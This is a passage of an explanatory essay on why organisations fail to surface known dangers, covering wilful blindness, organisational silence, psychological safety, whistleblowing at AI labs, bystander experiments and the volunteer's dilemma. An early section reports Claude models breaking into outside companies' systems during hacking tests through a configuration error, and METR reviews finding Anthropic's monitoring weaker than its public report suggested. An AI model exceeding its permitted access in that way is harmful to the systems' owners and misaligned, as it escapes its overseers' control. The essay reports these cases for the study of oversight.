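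The count of approved studies in Meta's reply makes a total ban on such research unlikely, but it does not show how many studies the lawyers refused or reworded. The privacy rule is real and could have led a well-meaning company to delete the recording, but it would not have stopped the company from asking the family for consent or investigating whether adults were approaching children. The advice on wording is harder to explain as ordinary caution, because vaguer findings are less useful to the people who have to fix a problem.

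### Telling the two apart

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The lawyer found no problems. The company had little reason to withhold this information unless it suspected that the lawyer would otherwise find one.

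An observer seldom has such clear evidence, but can start by comparing how much good and bad news reaches executives. Specialisation and overwork should stop both at similar rates. If the pump company's executives hear about 60 of every 100 good test results and 55 of every 100 bad ones, the structure is probably the cause. If they hear about 60 good results and 10 bad ones, something is filtering out the bad news. The executives may not have asked for this, because staff who fear a bad reaction will hold back bad news on their own.

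How leaders respond when someone offers to bring together what different teams know is therefore more telling. Executives who didn't know that three teams held related facts should be glad to find out, at least if finding out takes little time or money. Executives who want to stay ignorant will decline the offer, or ask for the answer by telephone rather than in writing. A restriction on sharing information is also more suspicious if it arrives just after a leak or a lawsuit than if it has been in place for years, though a company may have legitimate reasons to tighten its rules after a leak.

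Innocent structural secrecy can also turn into strategic ignorance if an executive learns that the teams don't share what they know and decides to leave the structure unchanged because it is convenient.

### Knowledge that Anthropic had but had not put together

AI labs generate far more records than their staff can read. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while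 gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further incidents of similar severity. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would be unlikely to search this widely, so the missed transcripts look like a failure to put information together. Staff found them while preparing to show their records to somebody else.

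Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Such a gap could easily arise if one team set up the contractors' access, another maintained the filters, and each assumed the other had applied the filters to the contractors' chats. A single careless team could also have caused it.

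### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the "low" estimate on claims that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm undetected, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the damage.

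METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

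METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Both versions reached the same conclusion, but a reader of the public report would have put too much trust in monitoring as a reason for it. That matters because the other main reason, that the models' abilities are limited, will weaken as the models improve, and the conclusion will then depend more on monitoring.

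METR could correct the impression the public version gave, but it could not go beyond what Anthropic had written down. If three teams at Anthropic each knew a fact that looked harmless on its own, and nobody had combined the facts, the danger would have been missing from both versions.

### Doubt that stayed in the private version

In November, METR published a further assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time based on employee interviews and about eleven weeks of access to internal data. METR also compared the public and private versions of the August report on this subject. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to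 be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

"Not yet twice as fast" is a fair summary of 1.97, but it leaves out how close the figure was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold by July.

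Anthropic's staff had written the doubts down and shown them to METR, so this was neither structural secrecy nor strategic ignorance within the company. But outsiders who had only the public version were in much the same position as the pump company's board.

An organisation's doubts about its own evidence can be left out of its reports even when they would reassure readers. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included results from a test of how well its model Claude Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The company told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the model was probably less capable than the results suggested. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that this made the reviewers slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

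### Why labs keep secrets

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to speed up, which would add to the risk that worried METR.

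He has a point, although it is also a convenient one for a company with competitors. Secrecy can make people safer when the secret is how to make a weapon, or a weakness in a monitoring system that an attacker could exploit. It can also make reports more honest, because people write more freely about their doubts when they don't expect them to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR judged that publishing any of the five passages Anthropic had cut would have had some downside for the company without telling the public much more about the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

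When fewer people can see a confidential design, fewer can spot a mistake in it. Suppose each person who sees the design has a 5% chance of noticing a hidden danger and a 0.1% chance of leaking it, and that these chances are independent.

| People who see the design | Chance that someone spots the danger | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 30 | 79% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

Going from 10 people to 30 nearly doubles the chance of spotting the danger and adds two percentage points to the chance of a leak. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what might leak. The added risk may be far too high for the files that make up a powerful model, which a thief could run without any safeguards, but worth accepting for a test result. The benefit also depends on who the extra people are. Twenty more software engineers would probably miss whatever the first ten people missed, while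 one person from the training team might notice it immediately.

### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

In the pump example, careful and honest people produce a dangerous machine. Some critics of AI labs claim more broadly that a lab could take reckless risks even if all its employees were responsible people who would rather it did not.

A company cannot lose more than everything it has. Suppose a cautious plan carries a 2% chance of bankruptcy and a reckless one a 1% chance of killing everyone. Either disaster would cost the company everything, but the reckless plan is half as likely to end in one, so it is the better plan if only the company's finances count.

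Employees would presumably object to a danger, but the company may never have to deal with all their objections together. It may tend to hire people who don't worry about the danger or who dislike making a fuss, and it may confine the evidence to a small team. An employee who refuses to help knows that the company can find a replacement, though it would have to stop if everyone refused at once. These habits may become common without anyone planning it, because companies that have them may outgrow the others.

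A more ordinary explanation is that most people at any large company have no firm views about where its technology is heading. They care about their pay, their colleagues and their families, and a company that grows quickly will hire many people like this without trying to. This explanation is less convincing for a lab that once attracted people with strong views about safety. If those people leave because they feel sidelined, and others like them don't apply, the lab will have fewer employees with such views even if it fires no one.

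The premise that the employees are responsible is also open to question. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic's technical staff feel more responsible than those at other labs, but thinks that much of the company trusts too readily that its competence will get it through. These are one observer's impressions, though they suggest that attitudes can differ a good deal within a lab. Employees may also approve of a risky plan because they expect a less careful competitor to take over if their company falls behind, in which case the company is not overriding their wishes.

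The claim is also hard to refute. If a lab's hiring rules turn out to be fair, a critic can blame a vague standard such as "cultural fit", and if that looks innocent, the critic can blame something subtler. Better evidence would come from asking staff in confidence whether they supported particular decisions, and from comparing the views of people who joined, stayed and left. Finding that most staff privately opposed a launch that went ahead would support the claim.

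Even when a company's structure keeps knowledge apart, somebody approves the launch, and chief executives decide which teams talk to each other and who sees the test results. The claim that everyone in the company acted responsibly is therefore most persuasive about junior staff, and about dangers that the leaders could not reasonably have discovered. If the leaders knew that the structure was keeping knowledge of a danger from the people who could stop it, and left the structure unchanged, they were not acting responsibly.

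## Why people who notice a problem stay silent

The pump company's three teams kept quiet because nobody on them had a worry to raise. In other cases, people have a worry but keep it to themselves. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) used the title phrase to describe employees widely withholding information about possible problems. They wanted to explain why most of a workforce may keep quiet about the same things, rather than why one person does.

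Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence*, a summary of their theory, says employees stay silent because they come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it is futile. It traces both beliefs to managers. Many managers feel threatened by criticism, especially from people below them, and some assume that staff are selfish, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Colleagues learn that speaking up is dangerous when a manager snaps at an engineer for mentioning a double dose, and that it is futile when the manager thanks her but does nothing. Managers may then mistake the silence for agreement. Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

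### Fear and futility

Both beliefs keep people silent, but they can need different remedies. Suppose the engineer values getting the pump fixed at 100 and would lose 100 if her manager punished her for raising the fault. She would also lose 5 in time and awkwardness by raising it.

| What she believes | Chance of a fix | Chance of punishment | Expected gain from speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 20% | 5 |
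| Speaking is more dangerous | 30% | 40% | −15 |
| Speaking is less useful | 10% | 20% | −15 |
| Speaking is safe but almost useless | 4% | 0% | −1 |

She would speak in the second and third rows if there were no risk of punishment. In the last row she has nothing to fear and still stays silent, so only a manager who acts on reports could change her mind. The federal employees who cared more about whether reporting would do any good than about protection from retaliation apparently reasoned in a similar way.

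*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) compares deciding whether to speak up to a calculation, but adds that fear distorts it, because a frightened person more easily remembers times when speaking up went badly and so overestimates the danger.

They interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, whom they found through part-time MBA classes at a large city university. Of the 40, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and nearly a quarter said they were not comfortable at all. Most gave more than one reason for their silence:

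| Reason | People out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Lack of experience, seniority or rank | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Worry about harming someone else | 8 |
| A distant or unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

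More people mentioned labels and relationships than punishment, but only by two or three. Milliken and colleagues argue that a label such as "troublemaker" can do as much damage as a formal penalty. Colleagues stop sharing information with the person and helping them, so their work suffers, and a poor performance review then seems to confirm the label. A rule against retaliation would have little effect on this, because none of the people involved has to do anything a court would recognise as a reprisal.

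The study used a small, fairly young sample of business students, who were recalling past events. The question also covered concerns of any kind. The most common subject people felt unable to raise was the competence of a colleague or boss (15 people), and only eight people mentioned ethics or fairness. The study is therefore better evidence of why people keep quiet than of how often they keep quiet about danger.

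Feeling powerless may do more to keep employees silent than low rank does. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes an experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key part in silence. Some Selected Stories' *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* summarises a survey of 439 full-time employees that found no difference in withholding by gender, education or income. This suggests that well-paid specialists can feel as unable to influence their managers as junior clerks do.

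### Unspoken rules and bad news

Some people stay silent without making any calculation. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper, which people absorb and seldom question. They began with about 200 interviews at a large technology company, where staff held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. A survey then checked whether people elsewhere held similar beliefs, and two further studies built questionnaires to measure five of them. Agility Visual lists the five, which the engineer might apply as follows:

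| Unspoken rule | How the engineer might apply it |
|---|---|
| People take criticism of their work personally | The software lead designed the dosing feature and will be offended |
| Don't speak without solid data or a solution | She has eleven odd seconds and no idea how to fix them |
| Don't go over the boss's head | The safety director would ask why her manager had not told him |
| Don't embarrass the boss in public | She cannot mention it in the launch meeting |
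| Speaking up harms careers | She is due for promotion in the spring |

The rule about solid data is especially harmful to safety, because early warnings are nearly always incomplete. By the time the engineer has proof and a remedy, the pump may be in hospitals. Each of the other rules makes some sense as good manners, which may be why people rarely examine them.

Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped to predict silence even after they allowed for other known influences.

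Older research suggests that people dislike passing on bad news even when they have nothing to lose. In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, short for keeping mum about undesirable messages. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other reasons for reluctance, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. Participants still passed on good news more readily than bad.

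*It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment with 309 people, who were also more reluctant to give bad news than good. It made no difference whether the recipient had contacted them in person, by text or by email. Their reluctance seemed to come mainly from a private fear of distressing the recipient. Eight of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees described a similar motive, including one who kept quiet to spare a predecessor who was about to retire. The engineer may say nothing because she likes the software lead, even if neither he nor anyone else would hold it against her if she spoke up.

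### The hospital teams that reported more errors

Amy Edmondson, a management scholar at Harvard, popularised the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not be punished or held against anyone. The term describes a team rather than a bold individual. Lean Blog's *Amy Edmondson on Psychological Safety* (2020) explains that it does not mean lower standards or an end to accountability. A psychologically safe team can still tell an engineer that her test was sloppy, as long as it doesn't humiliate her for admitting it.

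Edmondson came to the idea through a puzzling result she published in 1996. She studied drug errors by eight nursing teams in two hospitals, expecting the better-led teams to make fewer. The highest recorded error rate was about ten times the lowest, but the rates were higher in teams that rated their leadership and working relationships more highly. She suspected that these teams were more willing to admit errors, so she sent an assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers to observe all eight. The assistant's ranking of how openly the nurses discussed mistakes closely matched the ranking by recorded errors.

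This finding was suggestive but not conclusive, because the study covered only eight teams and the open teams might really have made more mistakes. In 2006 Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborn babies. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses safer than respiratory therapists, but rank mattered less where the lead doctors invited and valued other people's views.

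The number of reports an organisation receives is the number of problems multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose one hospital ward has 10 drug errors a month and its nurses report 80% of them, while another has 30 and its nurses report 10%. The first ward records 8 errors and the second 3, so a director who looked only at the reports would mistake the second ward for the safer one. A bonus for few reports would give staff another reason to keep quiet.

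Firms with more internal reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer serious lawsuits, according to a 2020 study of nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry and wants labs to publish their reporting policies, cites the study in *AI Companies*. Well-run firms may simply have both more reports and less misconduct, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that few reports are a good sign. Directors can check a low count against a measure that doesn't depend on people's willingness to speak. In a hospital, this could be a random review of patients' charts.

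### How strong the evidence for psychological safety is

In 2017 Lance Frazier and colleagues combined the results of 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. People who reported more psychological safety also tended to share more information, learn more from their work and perform better.

The main criticism of this research is that most of it relies on questionnaires in which the same people rate both how safe their team feels and how it behaves. A cheerful respondent may rate everything highly. Success may also make a team feel safe, rather than the other way round. Part of the link between feeling safe and speaking up is also built into the measure, because Edmondson's standard questionnaire asks whether team members can bring up problems and tough issues.

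Psychological safety within a team also does not guarantee that its members will act honestly. In a 2011 study of 126 student teams, Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis found that teams whose members judged actions mainly by their results were more likely to cheat if they also felt psychologically safe. Members who trust one another can presumably suggest a dishonest plan as freely as they can object to one. And even members who feel completely safe with one another may think speaking up is futile if their reports go to an executive who ignores them.

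### Exit, voice and loyalty

An engineer who is too frightened or discouraged to complain can resign instead. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline, exit (leaving it) and voice (trying to change it from within). Economists had tended to favour exit, because they expected the loss of customers or staff to push a badly run organisation to improve.

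Hirschman noticed that competition can make an organisation less likely to improve. He argued that competition from lorries helped keep Nigeria's railways inefficient. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch, and they would also have complained loudest. The railways' managers could tolerate the lost revenue and no longer had to listen to the complaints.

Problems can also go unreported because the people who noticed them leave. Suppose four engineers are worried about a pump and each has an independent 30% chance of raising the concern. The chance that at least one does is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). If the three with the best job offers leave without saying anything, it falls to 30%. But a manager also has more reason to listen to an engineer who might otherwise leave.

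Loyalty can affect this balance by strengthening critics. A loyal engineer who could leave stays and argues, and her threat to resign carries weight because everyone knows she would hate to do it. Loyalty can also mute critics, as with the officials Hirschman discussed who opposed the Vietnam War inside President Johnson's administration but did not resign. Colleagues treated them as official dissenters, which let everyone feel that the opposing case had been heard and made their objections predictable and easy to discount. The officials could always tell themselves that things would be even worse if they left.

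OpenAI lost many of its safety-minded staff in early 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left. Four of them appeared not to have signed the November 2023 letter in which 95% of staff demanded Sam Altman's return, just after the board had dismissed him. This fits Hirschman's account of critics leaving, although OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the eight for alleged leaks.

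Departures can also strengthen the protests of those who stay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which draws on a dozen employees at several labs, quotes one Anthropic employee who told colleagues in a message, "It's what we've all been saying". Six of the dozen said some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development. Hirschman came to accept that exit and voice can work together, writing in 1993 that the flight of East Germans to the West in 1989 had encouraged those who stayed to protest.

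### What lab insiders say about reporting channels

AIWI has interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies, including contractors, and run an anonymous survey. It reports that many did not know of their companies' internal whistleblowing systems or did not understand them. One respondent wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider said that managers would automatically learn that an employee had taken training on how to report.

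Others knew about the channels but distrusted them. AIWI's research suggests that some employees expect a report to achieve nothing, or suspect that the system is a trap. One respondent anticipated "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", similar to the slow damage that Milliken and colleagues describe. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that complaints at OpenAI went through the same legal team that would have to defend the company, which makes distrust there easier to understand.

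These accounts establish that such worries exist at some labs, but not how common they are. AIWI doesn't say how many people it questioned or break the answers down by company. People with a grievance may have been keener to talk, and AIWI campaigns for better reporting systems, so it has an interest in the result. The accounts are also becoming dated, as The Information reports that OpenAI has since updated its policy on whistleblower complaints, following similar steps by Anthropic.

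A newer survey may give a fuller picture. In 2026, AIWI invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about barriers to speaking up, the channels they would use and how their company evaluates concerns. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it. AIWI has promised a report but appears not to have published any results by early December 2026.

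The survey includes questions that only employees of these companies should be able to answer, which should help keep out impostors. But the survey cannot correct for who chooses to take part. Angry employees may be especially willing to respond, while the most frightened may avoid even an anonymous form, so the results could be biased in either direction.

Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82% of AI workers surveyed for Movchan Agency had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim would count. The survey also wasn't limited to frontier labs, so the 82% is weak evidence of how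 many people at those labs have kept quiet about a danger.

### How dismissals affect those who remain

Employees learn whether it is safe to speak partly by watching what happens to others, and they often have to guess at the reasons. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues may conclude that the dissent was the reason and tell others so, whether or not it is true.

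Fear may also be keeping people silent at OpenAI, which fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak around the start of October 2026. In a public letter, the three wrote that the company's statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), by AIWI's founder and two co-authors, reports Balesni's claim that OpenAI had lost trust in him for talking too much to outside safety organisations.

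OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it said, as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the company has kept most of its evidence private. Most of OpenAI's staff probably cannot either, and an employee who is unsure why three colleagues lost their jobs has reason to be careful about raising concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, make the same point about a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections.

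Employees at the labs do speak up, though. The three fired researchers wrote in their letter that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the dismissals. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports their claim that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. In November, more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios for Mills's (2026) article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

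People may debate the pace of AI openly but still hesitate to report particular failures. Someone who signs a petition for a slowdown acts alongside other signatories and need not accuse any colleague of a mistake. An employee who thinks her manager has misread a safety test has to criticise someone she works with every day, probably alone and without conclusive data. The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed were most likely to keep quiet about problems with a colleague's or boss's performance.

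## Why a problem known to many may be raised by none

An engineer may not report the double dose even if she expects her manager to welcome the report and fix the pump. Eleven other people received the same log, so she assumes somebody has already told him. If all twelve assume this, nobody tells him.

A group may stay silent because of what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act when others could act too. It can also stay silent through pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly think most others do not. Suppose everyone in a launch meeting privately doubts that a pump is ready. Each person sees calm faces around the table and concludes that nobody else is worried. Some then drop their doubts, and others keep quiet to avoid looking foolish.

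Diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance look the same to an observer, but they come from opposite beliefs. In the first, an engineer stays silent because she thinks her colleagues share her concern and don't need her to voice it, while in the second she thinks they don't share it. A remedy for one can therefore leave the other in place or make it worse. Announcing that most of the staff are worried would correct pluralistic ignorance but could worsen diffusion, because everyone would have more reason to leave the report to someone else. Making one named engineer responsible for reporting faults would deal with diffusion, but she might still be swayed by her colleagues' apparent calm.

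Pluralistic ignorance occurs even on company boards. In a 2005 study of American companies, James Westphal and Michael Bednar found that outside directors tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared their concerns about the firm's strategy, which made them less likely to raise those concerns.

### A seizure over the intercom

A misleading news story prompted the best-known experiments on diffusion of responsibility. In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and that none had called the police. According to Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, researchers later found no evidence for the 38 passive witnesses, and police records showed that some people had tried to call for help. The newspaper admitted in 2016 that it had exaggerated, but the experiments' results do not depend on the story.

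In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students sit in separate rooms and discuss college life over an intercom that let only one person speak at a time. One voice mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. All the other voices each student heard, including this one, were recordings. Each student believed either that she alone could hear the seizure or that one or four others could hear it too, and she could not find out what they were doing.

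| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener in such a group would report before the fit ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column treats the listeners as independent, as Darley and Latané do in their estimates. Each student was much less likely to act when she thought others were listening. But a victim with five listeners would have been about as likely to get help before the fit ended as a victim with one, because more people could have helped. He would have waited longer, though. After 45 seconds, a single listener had a roughly 50% chance of having reported the fit, while nobody in the largest groups had. If hospitals were already using the faulty pump, a delay in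 reporting the fault could be as deadly as never reporting it.

The groups were small, so the percentages are rough. Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students who thought others were listening said this had not affected what they did, but the results contradict them. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore be hard to detect by asking employees why they kept quiet. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees did not commonly say they kept quiet because they expected somebody else to speak, but some may have been relying on this without realising it.

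### Smoke in the waiting room

The students on the intercom could not see one another, so other people's calm could not mislead them. In another 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley had people complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. According to *Bystander Apathy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 75% of those who were alone left to report the smoke, but when three participants sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of participants reported it.

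If each of the three had still had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have done so in 98% of the groups. Most of those who stayed had decided that there was no fire, and some suggested steam or vapour from the air conditioning, so they did not usually think they were leaving a fire for someone else to report. It makes sense to follow other people's reactions when they know more, but nobody in the room knew more than the others, and each was probably hiding some unease while watching the rest.

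This experiment was also small, with only eight groups of three, but an odd test result is more like the smoke than the seizure. Eleven seconds of double dosing could have an innocent cause, so the engineer will naturally look to see whether the software team seems worried. Pluralistic ignorance can thus stop her from recognising the failure at all, whereas with diffusion of responsibility she recognises the failure but does not think it is her job to raise it.

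### Street fights and offices

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when an attacker was present, when helping carried a physical risk, and when the bystanders were not strangers. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster, and that other bystanders can provide physical support.

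Most of these differences suggest the effect should be fairly strong in an office. A fault in a test log doesn't look like an emergency, and the engineer risks embarrassment or her career rather than injury. But her colleagues are not strangers, which should weaken the effect.

Most experiments measure how likely each person is to help, but a victim needs to know how likely it is that anyone will. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be helped?*, studied this using security-camera footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). Help was also more likely when more people were present. PsyPost points out that the cameras covered areas with many bars and nightclubs, so some bystanders may have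 been drunk and readier to take risks.

This is good evidence against the popular idea that crowds usually stand by and watch, but it is less reassuring about whether anyone at a pump company will raise a problem. Everyone in a street can see the fight and whether anybody has stepped in, whereas the engineer cannot see whether a colleague has emailed the manager.

Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, surveyed teams and managers at a Fortune 500 company and ran two experiments. The experiments involved 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults, according to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019). In all three studies, people were less willing to raise an issue when more of their colleagues knew about it. This remained true after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do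 any good, so diffusion of responsibility appears to keep employees quiet in addition to fear and a sense of futility.

Hussain and colleagues argue that the effect is most likely where employees generally get on well with their managers, and their studies support this. An approachable manager makes employees less afraid to speak, but also gives them more reason to think somebody else already has. The evidence is limited because the 440 adults responded to an imagined scenario and the company survey was correlational. The main result also concerns each person's willingness to speak rather than whether the problem gets reported. If fifty people know about a fault, the manager may still hear about it from one of them even if each is fairly unwilling to report it.

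### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game in which a group may stay silent even though each member would gain by speaking up if nobody else did. Suppose *n* engineers know about the double dose. If at least one tells the manager, he fixes the pump and each engineer gains *b*. Anyone who tells him loses a smaller amount, *c*, for example by having an awkward conversation. If nobody tells him, they all get nothing.

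An engineer who was the only one to know about the problem would always speak up, because b − c is more than zero. When several engineers know, each would prefer that someone else spoke up. Suppose each stays silent with the same probability *q*.

1. An engineer who speaks gets b − c, whatever the others do.
2. An engineer who stays silent gets b unless all the others are silent too. The chance of that is qⁿ⁻¹, so on average she gets b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹).
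3. If speaking paid better, they would all speak, and any one of them could then save *c* by keeping quiet. If silence paid better, they would all be silent, and any one of them could gain by speaking. The situation is therefore stable only if both pay the same: b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹).
4. This simplifies to qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so each engineer stays silent with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
5. The chance that nobody speaks is qⁿ, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

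If speaking costs a fifth of what each engineer gains from the repair, c/b is 0.2.

| Engineers who know | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% |

Five people who each have a constant, independent 26% chance of getting a problem fixed are more likely to succeed than one such person. In Diekmann's game, adding people makes success less likely, because each engineer becomes less willing to speak, and this outweighs the effect of having more people who could. But however large the group, the chance that nobody speaks never rises above c/b, the ratio of what a member loses by speaking to what she gains if the problem is fixed. A team is therefore very likely to stay silent only if that loss is almost as large as the gain. Among ten engineers, raising c/b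 from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the chance that nobody speaks from 17% to 46%.

The result assumes that all the engineers stand to gain and lose the same amounts, and that each thinks only of her own gain and loss. It also assumes that they all know about the fault and know that the others know, that one report is enough, and that they decide at the same moment without talking to each other. Real engineers can ask whether anyone has told the manager, or wait a week and see. They may also agree that one of them will report the fault. That agreement is stable too, since the chosen engineer knows that nobody else will speak and the others know that she will.

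Experiments only partly support Diekmann's model. In 2017 Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith had people play the game in groups of different sizes. As the model predicts, each person volunteered less often in a larger group. But larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction and closer to what the cameras recorded in the street. People seem to volunteer more often than the model predicts when many others could do it. A larger group is therefore not necessarily more likely to stay silent, though a manager would still be unwise to assume that someone among a hundred employees must have spoken up.

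### What changes when someone speaks publicly

One report is often not enough. A manager may dismiss a single worried engineer but listen to six, and an employee who criticises her company in public may feel much safer as the tenth critic than as the first. Her colleagues' statements then give her more reason to speak, the opposite of their effect in Diekmann's game.

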